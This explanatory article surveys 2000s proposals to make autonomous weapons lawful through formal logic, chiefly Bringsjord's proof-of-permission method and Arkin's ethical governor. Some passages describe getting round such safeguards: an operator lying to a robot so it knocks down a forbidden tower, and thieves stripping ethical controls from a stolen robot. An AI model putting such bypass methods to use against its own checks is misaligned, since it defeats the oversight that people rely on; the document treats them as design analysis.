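# Formal logic as an ethical constraint on autonomous weapons: the proposals of the 2000s and why they were not adopted

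## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and formal logic

In the mid-2000s, a few American researchers with military funding looked for a way to know beforehand that a machine would obey the law if it one day decided when to fire a weapon. They turned to formal logic, the exact study of which conclusions follow from which premises. They wanted people to write legal and moral rules in a logical notation, and an armed robot to attack only when it could prove from those rules and the facts it had that the attack was permissible.

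The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that powerful machines might escape human control, and some readers concluded that nobody could guarantee their good behaviour. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) disagreed in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They asked how people could know "ahead of time" that a robot would act correctly. They required that the grounds for confidence be expressible in plain English, and that the limits on the robot come from the particular ethical code its human overseers had chosen. The choice of code matters a good deal for a weapon, because a commander needs to know that the machine will follow a specific body of law and specific orders, not just that it usually behaves well.

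### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The US Defense Department's later policy, Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same words. A United Nations expert group adopted a report on such weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair called its definition a "working characterization" that depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also distinguished attackers who pick out a particular enemy formation themselves from those who give the system a class of targets and let it choose objects within that class. Choosing within a class does not exclude a system from the definition. None of this has treaty force. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*,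 reported that the talks of November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and will continue until 2028.

A remotely piloted drone such as the American Predator falls outside the definition, because a person at a control station watches the video, picks the target and fires. Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of finding, identifying and tracking a target, deciding to attack it, and assessing the damage. Software can fly a Predator and do several of these jobs, such as keeping the camera on a moving truck, but the drone still counts as remotely piloted as long as a person decides whether to attack. Arkin and Moshkina made the same distinction in *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*. They thought a robot that works as an extension of the soldier raises only the familiar ethical questions about weapons, since a human remains in control throughout, but they found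 the ethics "unclear" once the robot can use lethal force without human consent at that moment.

Automatic defences are harder to classify. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles on their way to a warship. Contratto, an American air force officer, noted in *The Decline of the Military Ethos and Profession of Arms* (2011) that Phalanx, the Patriot missile and the army's defences against rockets and mortars could all run fully autonomously while people monitored them. A literal reading of the definition therefore includes Phalanx. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan accordingly listed Phalanx, land mines and cruise missiles in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) as existing weapons that were autonomous "to some degree".

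Phalanx has a narrower task than a robot that searches a town for enemy fighters. It guards one ship against fast incoming objects, and the crew decides when to switch it on. The robot has to tell a rifleman from a farmer carrying a tool, and do so again at every corner. The proposals of the 2000s were about robots that search. Contratto, who wanted a ban on autonomous attack, set defensive systems aside because they rest on the right of self-defence, though a case in his own footnotes shows that they can also be involved in killing civilians. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, with the ship's Aegis defence system in a semi-autonomous mode, shot down an Iranian airliner that had been misidentified as an F-14 fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. A human had authorised the shot, so requiring human approval does not guarantee that such mistakes will be prevented.

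### The rules such a weapon would have to obey

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Their core is the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which 196 states have joined, and the later protocols, which have fewer parties. A scenario in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, shows the main principles at work. An unmanned aircraft may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside "kill zones" marked out before the mission. In the second zone, it finds an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone parked taxi to the south.

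Distinction, which Arkin's papers usually call discrimination, is the legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An aircraft may aim at a military convoy, for example, but not at a taxi. A person's status can also change within seconds, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target.

Proportionality is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Suppose the only bomb on board would destroy the convoy but also bring down a wing of the hospital. The convoy would still be a lawful target, but the attack would be unlawful if the expected deaths in the hospital were excessive compared with the advantage of destroying a few trucks. Arkin and his co-authors word the principle more loosely, as avoiding more force than the objective requires. Dropping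 the bomb could satisfy their version, if nothing less would stop the convoy, and still be illegal.

Military necessity is the principle that force must serve a legitimate military purpose. If a first strike has left an army's trucks burnt out and empty, a second strike would gain nothing, so the principle forbids it even if no civilians are near.

Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority that specify when and how its forces may use force on a given mission. American commanders draw them up with military lawyers, and the rules must stay within the laws of war, though they are often stricter. Under the kill zone rules, for example, an aircraft could not attack a convoy one kilometre outside the zone, even if the convoy were a lawful target. Rules of engagement also change from one mission to the next, so any machine that follows them must be able to accept new ones.

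Some of these rules are much easier than others to turn into something a computer can check. The edge of a kill zone can be written as a list of coordinates, but the law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" civilian harm.

### From a rule to a proof

Formal logic replaces ordinary sentences with symbols and fixes exactly which steps from one sentence to another are allowed. Take the rule "if a building is a hospital, the aircraft does not attack it" and the fact "the building to the west is a hospital". With *w* for that building, the reasoning runs:

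- Rule: for every *x*, Hospital(*x*) → not Attack(*x*)
- Fact: Hospital(*w*)
- Conclusion: not Attack(*w*)

The first of the two steps puts *w* in place of *x* in the rule. The second is modus ponens, by which "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q"; Bringsjord and colleagues describe it as the cornerstone of logic and mathematics. Both steps depend only on the form of the sentences, so a computer can carry them out, and a second program can check them, without any grasp of what a hospital is. A proof is a finite series of such steps, and logicians write Φ ⊢ P when a proof leads from a set of premises Φ to a conclusion P.

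A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. If an aircraft's sensors misidentify a hospital as a barracks, the system will not apply its rule about hospitals, even though its reasoning is valid.

The rule above has a defect of its own, because it describes what the aircraft does, while law says what the aircraft must not do. People and machines break rules. "The aircraft attacked the hospital" and "attacking the hospital is forbidden" can both be true, and a logic that has only "true" and "false" to work with has no ready way to keep the two apart. Deontic logic is formal logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. One operator is enough to define all three. If O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory, then

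- *p* is forbidden when O(not *p*) holds, that is, when it is obligatory that *p* not happen;
- *p* is permitted when O(not *p*) does not hold, that is, when *p* is not forbidden.

In the scenario, attacking the hospital is forbidden. Attacking the convoy with a small enough weapon is permitted but not obligatory. An order to destroy the convoy would make the attack obligatory.

The textbook system, standard deontic logic, adds two main principles to ordinary logic. The first is that if it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and *p* ought to be, then *q* ought to be. The second rules out contradictory duties, so that if *p* ought to be, then it is not the case that "not *p*" ought to be. The second principle causes problems when rules come from different sources. Suppose that an order requires the destruction of every vehicle in the zone, that the law protects ambulances, and that an ambulance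 drives in. The rules yield a duty to attack it and a duty not to, which the system treats as a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including permission for any attack. To avoid this, someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

Bringsjord and colleagues point out that standard deontic logic has a second shortcoming for robotics, which is that it contains no agents. In the statement "It ought to be that the wounded receive care", the duty could fall on the robot, its operator or a medic. The group therefore turned to a newer logic for stating that a named agent ought to see to it that something happens.

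Arkin and colleagues hold that the laws of war fit such a notation because they consist of specific prohibitions, permissions and obligations. This is plausible for a ban on attacking hospitals but much less obvious for proportionality.

Formal verification is the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. A specification for an armed aircraft might read: "the weapon never releases while the aim point lies inside a listed no-strike area". Engineers can test this by flying thousands of simulated missions, but the next mission may differ from all of them. Bringsjord and colleagues put this objection in terms of induction, noting that a prediction of future success can be false even if every trial has succeeded. Bringsjord (2006) was blunter in the slides for a talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*: "Enumerative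 induction will get us killed." A proof covers every case that the specification describes, including those that nobody thought to test. It does not cover anything left out of the specification, so it gives no protection to a hospital missing from the list of no-strike areas. Verification also usually means checking the whole program before use. A robot that looks for a proof each time it is about to act is doing something related but different, and one would still want to verify the software that finds and checks its proofs.

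### The setting, 2004 to 2009

American forces in these years flew armed robots and were preparing more for use on the ground. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs 2010), a set of slides on Arkin's work, shows the machines of the period: the Predator, the Fire Scout unmanned helicopter, the armed SWORDS version of the small TALON ground robot, and Lockheed Martin's MULE vehicle. People made the decisions to fire, and as late as February 2011 Contratto wrote that humans remained directly "in the loop", especially when a system was on the offensive.

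The army's plans went further than its practice. It was developing the Future Combat System, a large modernisation programme, and Arkin and Moshkina expected this to include armed successors to an experimental unmanned ground vehicle. Arkin's plainest evidence of the army's intent was a 2007 solicitation, a document inviting outside proposals. According to the passage that Briggs reproduces, the army expected armed unmanned systems to become extremely common and to operate on their own for long periods, with the human operator making the final decision to attack a target. The army added that "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention should also be considered", under conditions set by the user. A solicitation commits an army to very little, but this one shows that the army was openly inviting ideas for fully autonomous weapons, and it gave researchers a reason to think the legal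 problem would arise within their working lives.

The abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the killings of civilians at Haditha, both in Iraq, made the problem of lawful conduct more pressing. Arkin and Moshkina began from these cases and asked whether machines might follow the rules better than soldiers had.

Meanwhile, researchers in a small academic field, machine ethics, had begun to ask how a computer could act on moral principles. Most of them had no special interest in war. A workshop paper of 2004 gave the field an early theoretical outline, and a symposium followed in the autumn of 2005. Its programme, published by AAAI (2005), the American association for AI research, shows how little the researchers agreed on method. One paper described a mobile robot built on utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Another discussed what particularism,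 which doubts that morality consists of general rules, could teach about moral thinking. A third, "Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic", took the approach that Bringsjord's group pursued.

The armed forces paid for some of the work. The Air Force's research laboratory at Rome, New York, supported Bringsjord and colleagues. Arkin, who directed the Mobile Robot Lab at Georgia Tech, proposed a project to the Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. The sum was tiny by the standards of weapons development. The first year was for surveying opinion on lethal robots, the second for designing a system and the third for building a working prototype. Arkin told the magazine that the subject had been "a hard sell".

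Two proposals came out of this setting. In 2006 Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed that robots perform only actions that can be proved permissible under a code that humans have chosen. Between 2007 and 2009 Arkin proposed the "ethical governor", a software component that checks an armed robot's lethal actions against stored legal constraints before the robot takes them, and blocks those that fail. The phrase "formally verified ethical weapons" describes the ambition behind both proposals, but nobody built a weapon that carried a mathematical proof of its own lawfulness. The 2006 paper worked through a case in an imaginary hospital, and Arkin's governor ran in a simulator.

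## Robots that act only on a proof of permission

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that a robot should act only when it has a proof that the action is permitted. Their proposal covers any robot whose conduct raises ethical questions, and they mention battlefield robots on the first page of their paper. Arkin told Robohub that his group was "certainly not the first" to use deontic logic in this way, and named Bringsjord.

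Under the proposal, a robot must take only permissible actions and must perform every action that is obligatory for it, except where actions tie or conflict. Without the second requirement, a robot could satisfy its code by standing still. If the code requires a nursing robot to relieve patients' pain, the robot breaks it by doing nothing while a patient needs relief.

### From a code to a permitted action

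People first choose an ethical code. The authors took no side between moral theories and allowed mixtures, such as a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses alongside a strict duty-based rule on mercy killing. The code also needs rules for each job. In a hospital, it would classify each medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory. In war, it would have to ban harming non-combatants, "save perhaps for certain very special cases", and much of the law on civilian harm concerns those exceptions.

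Specialists then rewrite the code as formulas and add two sets of facts. The first contains general truths about time, events and actions, for example that if noon is later than ten o'clock and ten is later than eight, noon is later than eight. The second describes the place where the robot works, including the floor plan. The code and these facts are the premises, the Φ in Φ ⊢ P. Before the robot acts, its software searches for a proof from these premises that the action is permissible.

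If the software reaches no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and a team of people settles the matter. Bringsjord wrote in his slides that people have to help "because machines are such dim reasoners". The team uses an interactive reasoning program to query automatic provers and can use the answers in its own arguments.

The robot therefore does nothing by default. If its code has no rule about cutting the power to a building, it can prove neither that doing so is prohibited nor that it is permitted, so it has to wait. This seems a sound default for a machine that can kill. But a robot that waits for people whenever its code has a gap is not autonomous at those moments, and its enemy may act during the delay.

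Many automatic provers use resolution, whose output hardly anyone can read. The group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute insisted on natural deduction so that an overseer could follow the proof. Natural deduction follows the way mathematicians argue, for example by supposing the opposite of what they want to show, deriving a contradiction and dropping the supposition. Software would then translate the proof into ordinary English. The translation software may have taken longer to develop than the group expected. The publication list of its laboratory, RAIR Lab (2022), includes a paper from that year called "Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal Logic Proofs".

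### Why the authors preferred proof to testing

Proponents considered moral codes already close to logical form, because ethicists state their theories in sentences and argue from one sentence to the next. Logic had also served computer science remarkably well. For weapons, the most important reason to use logic is trust, because a proof, unlike a run of successful tests, does not rest on induction.

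The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because a proof that an action is permissible assumes facts such as which patient is in which bed, and people trust such observations because similar ones have usually been right. The article was also more modest than Bringsjord's talk of the same year, in which he called logic "our only hope" on a slide. In the article, he and his coauthors wrote that they could see no rival method, "but that doesn't mean there isn't one".

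### From what ought to be to who ought to do it

Standard deontic logic has three axioms, or strictly three patterns for axioms:

- A1: every tautology of ordinary logic, such as "P or not P"
- A2: O(P → Q) → (O(P) → O(Q))
- A3: O(P) → not O(not P)

It also has two rules of inference, modus ponens and a rule that derives O(P) from P. The second rule applies only when P is a theorem, meaning that P can be proved without any premises about the world. It therefore can't be used to infer from the fact that a bomb hit a school that the bomb ought to have hit it.

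Even harmless orders produce odd results in this system. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami, 2007) recalls a classic case in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. "P implies P or Q" is a tautology, so the second rule makes it obligatory, and A2 then carries the obligation from P to "P or Q". By the same steps, an order to guard a bridge produces a duty to guard the bridge or shell the town. A robot that also fulfils its original duty does no harm, but software that acted on the derived duty alone could fulfil it by shelling the town.

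Because standard deontic logic has no place for agents, the authors replaced it with a logic by the philosopher John Horty, for which Murakami had worked out the axioms. It belongs to a family that logicians call "stit", for "sees to it that", and two of its operators matter here:

- Does(*a*, P): agent *a* sees to it that P
- Ought(*a*, P): agent *a* ought to see to it that P

The paper distinguishes the second formula from "it ought to be the case that *a* sees to it that P". The difference comes from Horty's account of duty, in which an agent's choices divide the possible futures into groups, and each future has a value. One choice dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever the other agents do. The agent's duty is to take the dominant choice. The duty therefore depends on what this agent can secure by itself, which may differ from what would be best if everybody cooperated.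 Values of that kind belong to utilitarianism, so they fit a little awkwardly with the paper's neutrality between moral theories. Its example grades outcomes with plus and minus signs instead of numbers, to leave open how anyone measures them.

Software also has to find proofs in this logic. According to *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024), the group's first implementation, from 2005, let a computer verify proofs but did not provide a search that correctly terminates, automatic construction of explicit proofs, or an explanation when the search fails. The lack of guaranteed termination is a serious gap because the robot is supposed to stop and consult people when it gets no verdict, and a search that runs forever never reports failure. A timer would stop the robot, but it could not distinguish a forbidden action from one whose permission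 is hard to prove. Eighteen years after the proposal, Lyon and van Berkel supplied the first proof search for Horty's logic that always terminates. It returns a counterexample when no proof exists.

### Two robots in intensive care

The authors set their example in the year 2020, in a hospital where robots do most of the work. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and likely to recover. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. Each robot could do something bad:

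- *term*: R1 ends H1's life support without human authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die
- *delay*: R2 delays H2's medication to save the hospital money

The four candidate codes are J, O, J* and O*. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1. O (here the name of a code, not the operator) is closer to common sense and covers R2. J* and O* extend J and O to both robots.

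- J: Ought(R1, *term*)
- O: Ought(R2, not *delay*)
- J\*: everything in J, and Ought(R2, *delay*)
- O\*: everything in O, and Ought(R1, not *term*)

The two robots' choices combine into four outcomes, which the authors grade as follows.

| | R2 gives the medication | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 keeps life support on** | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| **R1 ends life support** | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

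One more premise connects duties to deeds. For each robot the authors assume that

Ought(*a*, Ought(*a*, P)) → Does(*a*, P).

In words, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, it does see to it that P. They call these doubled obligations "stringent" and treat the duties in the codes as stringent. For each code, they then ask the prover whether the best outcome, +!!, follows.

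- Under J, R1 ends the life support. The code leaves R2's conduct open, so the outcome is −! or −!!. The answer is no.
- Under O, R2 gives the medication, but R1 may do either thing. The best outcome is possible, and so is −!. Since nothing rules out the bad case, there is no proof, and the answer is again no.
- Under J\*, both robots do their worst, and the outcome is −!!. The answer is no.
- Under O\*, R1 keeps the life support on and R2 gives the medication. The best outcome follows, and the answer is yes.

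Murakami described the result as a system that picks the code with a desirable outcome. People had already done most of the picking by grading the outcomes and writing O\* to rule out both misdeeds. The example shows that the system runs, but does not test it on a case where the right answer is in doubt. It also departs from the stated method, which requires a proof before each action. The four queries instead compare whole codes, which overseers could do before the night shift begins.

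The proof depends on the premise that robots fulfil their obligations. Without it, O\* can be used to prove only that the robots ought to behave well. The paper likens the premise to a theorem of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, which states that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. It leaves the justification of the premise to human oversight. In a real robot, engineers would have to make the premise true by building a machine that cannot depart from its prover's conclusions.

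In two places, the article's English does not match its formulas. The errors are small, but they matter because the method relies on people checking formulas against English. The formula for J\* gives R2 the duty to delay the medication, but the English line below it names R1. The English for O\* presents H1's life being sustained as a fact, while the formula contains only R1's duty.

The example is a medical case, simple even by medical standards, with two identified patients who are neither hiding nor armed. The codes mention only two named robots and two actions, so they need no phrase like "for every human". According to a footnote, Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being, already requires a more expressive logic than the example uses. A ban on harming any non-combatant has the same form, so it would require one too.

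### When someone has already broken a rule

The paper named three threats to its method. The first was that people who work with robots will sometimes fail in their duties, which the two conditions for good robot behaviour do not allow for. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had shown in 1963 that standard deontic logic handles such failures badly. In the paper's version of his example, a surgeon, Jones, ought to operate. Let *s* be "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery" and *t* be "Jones tells the patient that he is going to".

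1. O(*s*). Jones ought to operate.
2. O(*s* → *t*). It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient.
3. not *s* → O(not *t*). If Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. not *s*. Jones doesn't operate.

All four can be true together, and the authors were willing to bet that this had happened in some hospital. Yet the axioms lead to a contradiction:

5. O(*s*) → O(*t*), from line 2 by A2.
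6. O(*t*), from lines 5 and 1 by modus ponens.
7. O(not *t*), from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
8. not O(not *t*), from line 6 by A3.

Line 8 contradicts line 7. A robot that acts on proofs can use this contradiction to prove that any action is permissible, including actions that have nothing to do with Jones. The safeguard therefore fails as soon as somebody does wrong, as Jones does here by staying away from the operating theatre.

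Much of war takes place after some duty has already been broken. The United Nations Charter forbids states to attack one another, and the laws of war set out how both sides must fight once one of them has. Chisholm's pattern also occurs on a smaller scale. Suppose four things are true: a unit ought to hold its fire near a village; it ought to be that, if the unit holds its fire, a medical robot stays at its post; if the unit shells the village, the robot ought not to stay; and the unit shells the village. These sentences have the same form as Chisholm's, and in standard deontic logic they imply that the robot ought both to stay and not to stay.

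Logicians call a duty that arises from a breach a contrary-to-duty obligation, and they have proposed many repairs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts them into five families. Deleting axiom A3, apparently the simplest repair, fails because in the usual systems one pair of conflicting duties still makes every action both obligatory and forbidden. A more promising approach makes each duty conditional on circumstances, so that O(*q* / *p*) means "given *p*, it ought to be that *q*". Lines 2 and 3 become O(*t* / *s*) and O(not *t* / not *s*). Since Jones does not operate, only the second applies to his situation, provided the logic does not apply the first merely because he ought to operate.

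The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed this idea by separating ideal duties from actual ones. If you have decided to break a promise, your ideal duty is to keep it and so have nothing to apologise for, but your actual duty is to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of the two duties should guide action, and that nobody can satisfy both. Someone programming a robot has to decide which one it will follow.

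The Rensselaer group also adopted a form of "ought" that specifies the situation in which a duty applies. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, report that their version blocks the standard contradictions. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, used answer set programming, in which software searches for sets of statements that satisfy every constraint the programmer has written. They report that writing obligations as constraints removes the old paradoxes. The contradiction raised in 2006 is therefore no longer a reason to reject the method. But the repairs differ on which duties follow from a breach, and several still imply, for instance, that one ought to keep a promise and also apologise for not keeping it. Overseers would therefore have to choose a repair as well as an ethical code.

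People who break rules may also lie about it. Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* takes up this worry with a story about a robot that must not knock down a tower of soda cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. The robot's reasoning about this one-line rule is faultless throughout, but the operator can still get it to break the rule. It refuses the order "knock down the red tower", then obeys an order to go straight ahead and drives into the tower. After its designers close that loophole, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and later claims that the owner has given the tower away. A version that disbelieves everything from an operator who has once given a forbidden order holds out, but it becomes useless to anyone who merely forgot which tower was whose.

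### Speed, and codes that nobody can state

The authors' second worry was speed, because proofs tend to take longer in more expressive logics. They replied that codes would be fairly small, that code and facts together should come to no more than about four million formulas, and that existing systems already reasoned over sets of that size fast enough. But the number of formulas is only part of the difficulty. Lyon and van Berkel cite a result that puts stit logic for several agents, even without duties, in a class of problems whose worst cases take time that grows at least exponentially with the length of the question. Practical cases may be far easier, but Lyon and van Berkel concede that such logical methods might not suit fast decisions.

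The last worry was generality. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that their approach is "impotent" if people cannot formulate a code for a robot. They strongly recommended that AI researchers not build robots for life-or-death situations when nobody can express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. Outside that limit, they added, "all bets are off". Their advice sets a test that any weapon would have to pass first. The laws of war exist in clear English, so an armed robot might pass in theory, but the laws would still have to be translated into formulas, which Bringsjord and colleagues did not attempt.

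### Controls in the operating system

Requiring a proof of permission protects nobody if the robot's other software can bypass the prover. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, imagined a NATO robot with excellent ethical controls that run as ordinary programs on top of its operating system. Terrorists steal the robot, remove the controls and keep the rest. They proposed an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system that separates the sensors and motors from all higher-level programs. Every planned action, and ideally every software update, would have to pass through this layer.

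They used an example to show why inspecting programs one at a time is not enough. A care robot receives a new "empathy" program, which obliges it to take care of a poor patient's needs. Another program records that the patient needs money and that the robot has no legal way to get any. The robot's general knowledge includes the facts that it must have money to give money, that it could get money only by selling drugs or by some legal activity, and that selling drugs is illegal. Its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each program passes inspection by itself. When they combined all the premises, a standard theorem prover found the contradiction. An operating system with a layer that ran this check could have discarded the new program before the robot sold any drugs.

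Here a contradiction signals a faulty program, which is much better than letting it justify any action. But the demonstration used standard deontic logic, which the authors admitted was problematic because of Chisholm's paradox. In that logic, a contradiction would also arise whenever Jones skipped his operation, even if no program was faulty.

The robot architecture Govindarajulu and Bringsjord were then building fell short of their own requirement. It was part of a Navy project on moral competence in robots. The project's programme officer, according to RPI's *teaching robots right from wrong*, was Paul Bello, a co-author of the 2006 article. The architecture's ethical reasoning ran in four layers above the operating system, from quick, shallow checks to slower, more expressive logics, and was used only when the system classified a situation as ethically charged. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord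 called this satisfactory for the military in the near term, "until we are granted engineering control at the OS level". Until then, someone who stole such a robot could do to it what the terrorists did in the parable.

### A suspect building and a locked gun

The group's later work relies heavily on the doctrine of double effect, a principle for acts that do both good and harm, long used in thinking about just war. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version, an act is permitted if it is not forbidden in itself, its benefits exceed its harms by a set margin, the agent intends only the good effects, and the harm is not the means to the good. They set aside a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, because it proved too hard to compute.

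Rules about intention need a logic that can express it. The group's "deontic cognitive event calculus" has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. To decide whether a harm is a means to a good effect, the software removes every premise that mentions the things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means. The group calls this definition "far from perfect" but good enough to simulate the scenarios that psychologists have used to study the doctrine in people. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) add that the group had also modelled virtue ethics and weakness of will, and that logics like theirs still needed new methods for finding proofs automatically.

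The 2006 method required a proof that an action is permissible. The 2017 version treats an action as "not forbidden" if there is no proof that it is forbidden. A gap in the ethical code that would have stopped the earlier robot therefore lets an action pass this part of the check, although the software must still prove that the benefits exceed the harms by the required margin.

*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) includes a military case. A NATO squad learns that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack on civilians, and must decide whether to destroy it. A high-altitude drone, two low-altitude drones (one of them faulty) and a wall-penetrating radar send inconsistent reports about who is inside. An adjudicating program weighs the reports and makes a recommendation.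 Other things being equal, it rates a claim as more reasonable the more of the machines report it, so several poor sensors could override one good one. The paper narrows the question to whether the benefits of the strike outweigh the harm. It treats blowing up a building as generally not forbidden in itself, and tests the strike against the doctrine of double effect without formalising the laws of war. The program's role has also changed, since it advises the squad, which makes the decision.

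Also in 2021, in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola proposed using logic to control weapons held by humans rather than robots. An AI system would lock a gun when firing it would be wrong. In their first simulation, the software proves that an attacker's shot is impermissible because it would deprive an innocent person of any chance to reach future goals, and it locks the gun. In the second, it applies the doctrine of double effect and leaves a gun unlocked so that it can be used to kill the attacker and save four law enforcement officers. On an ordinary laptop, the first proof took less than a second and the second took three seconds.

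Those times are encouraging given the 2006 worry about speed, although three seconds is a long wait for an officer under fire. The paper also responds to two objections. The first is that criminals would use guns without such a system, and the paper replies that AI in a city full of sensors could stop the attackers on their way. The second is that hackers would remove the system, so the paper proposes building it into the hardware, one level below the operating system. A harder requirement, from the paper's own list, is that the guarding system must be able to find out what the person with the gun intends. In the simulations, the system already had that knowledge as a formula.

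## The ethical governor for armed robots

Arkin's ethical governor also sits between a robot's decisions and its weapons, but it does much less reasoning than the software Bringsjord's group proposed, because it does not search for proofs. It compares each of its stored rules on lethal force with the robot's sensor data and blocks any attack that breaks one. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine from running too fast.

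Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, gives the fullest description of the ethical governor. It followed a 117-page technical report from 2007. In the report's conclusions, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Over the next two years, he and his students turned much of the design into working software.

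### Four additions to a robot's control system

The design starts from what roboticists call a hybrid control system. One part of it plans, for example by choosing a flight path. Another reacts directly to the sensors, for example by turning the aircraft towards a truck. Arkin added four components:

- Ethical behaviour control builds the rules into the reactions themselves, so that the robot does not propose unlawful attacks in the first place.
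- The ethical governor checks every lethal action that the control system does propose.
- The ethical adaptor compares the damage after an attack with the damage the robot expected, and takes weapons out of use if the result was worse.
- The responsibility advisor tells people before a mission what they are about to authorise, has them accept responsibility for it, and handles any request to override the governor.

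Arkin's final report to the Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor. It listed no separate prototype of ethical behaviour control, so in the simulations the governor had to catch every unlawful attack by itself.

Arkin's group described the governor as a "bolt-on component". Its only inputs are the control system's proposed actions and the sensor data, so engineers could attach it to many kinds of robot and inspect it separately. But it may also be easy to remove, a weakness Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later tried to fix by moving such checks into the operating system.

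The group defined the governor's task using sets. Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make, and let U be the lethal responses in P that break a rule. If a proposed response ρ is outside U, the governor passes it to the motors and weapons. If ρ is in U, the governor replaces it with the null response, which means no attack. It then reports the broken rule to the operator and to the planning software, which can look for another course of action. The definition is exact, but the governor's reliability depends on how the software decides which responses belong in U.

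### What a constraint contains

The governor stores each rule as a constraint, a record with several fields. The group's published example protects cultural property:

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
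| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field, classification, labels the constraint with a category such as discrimination or proportionality, and the software uses it only to order the checks. The descriptions are for human readers. The logical form states when the prohibition applies, in this case when the robot has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

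The formula in this example is stricter than its English description, which forbids attacks on cultural property. The formula forbids attacks on anything near such property, and a soldier who read only the description would not learn that. Somebody also has to decide how many metres count as "near".

Constraints from the laws of war go into what Arkin called long-term memory because they rarely change, and two people must give permission to alter them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. The same store can serve several missions because the governor ignores any constraint whose activity field marks it as inactive.

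Prohibitions can come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, but obligations to use force, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", come only from the rules of engagement. Arkin's robot may attack only when it has such an obligation, so it leaves a lawful target alone unless its orders cover targets of that kind. His rule is stricter on this point than the one Bringsjord's group proposed, under which a proof of permission was enough. Arkin and colleagues gave responsibility as one reason for the requirement. If the robot kills only when a written obligation requires it, investigators can trace each killing to the people who wrote and accepted that obligation.

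### From sensor readings to yes or no

The design assumes that the robot's perception software labels each object it detects with a pair (*p*, λ), where *p* is a class such as "combatant" and λ is the certainty of that label. Before the mission, people set a certainty threshold τ for each class. If the threshold for combatants is 0.9 and the software outputs (combatant, 0.8), the robot may not attack, but it can move closer or look from another angle to raise the certainty.

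Information may also come from other sources through the US military's Global Information Grid. The group had not yet decided how to combine these reports with the robot's own observations, but it expected to use probabilities.

A program called the evidence generator then turns all this into logical assertions, such as "target within kill zone" or "target in proximity of a medical facility". It posts them to the evidence blackboard, a store that the rest of the governor can read. The generator recomputes the assertions each time the control system proposes an action, so a target that has left the kill zone no longer counts as inside it.

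Each assertion is either present or absent, so it no longer carries a degree of certainty. Once a target has passed the threshold, the rules treat a certainty of 0.91 the same as 0.99. This makes the logic simple, and it makes the choice of threshold one of the most important moral decisions in the system, because the people who choose it are deciding how often they will accept the robot mistaking a civilian for a soldier.

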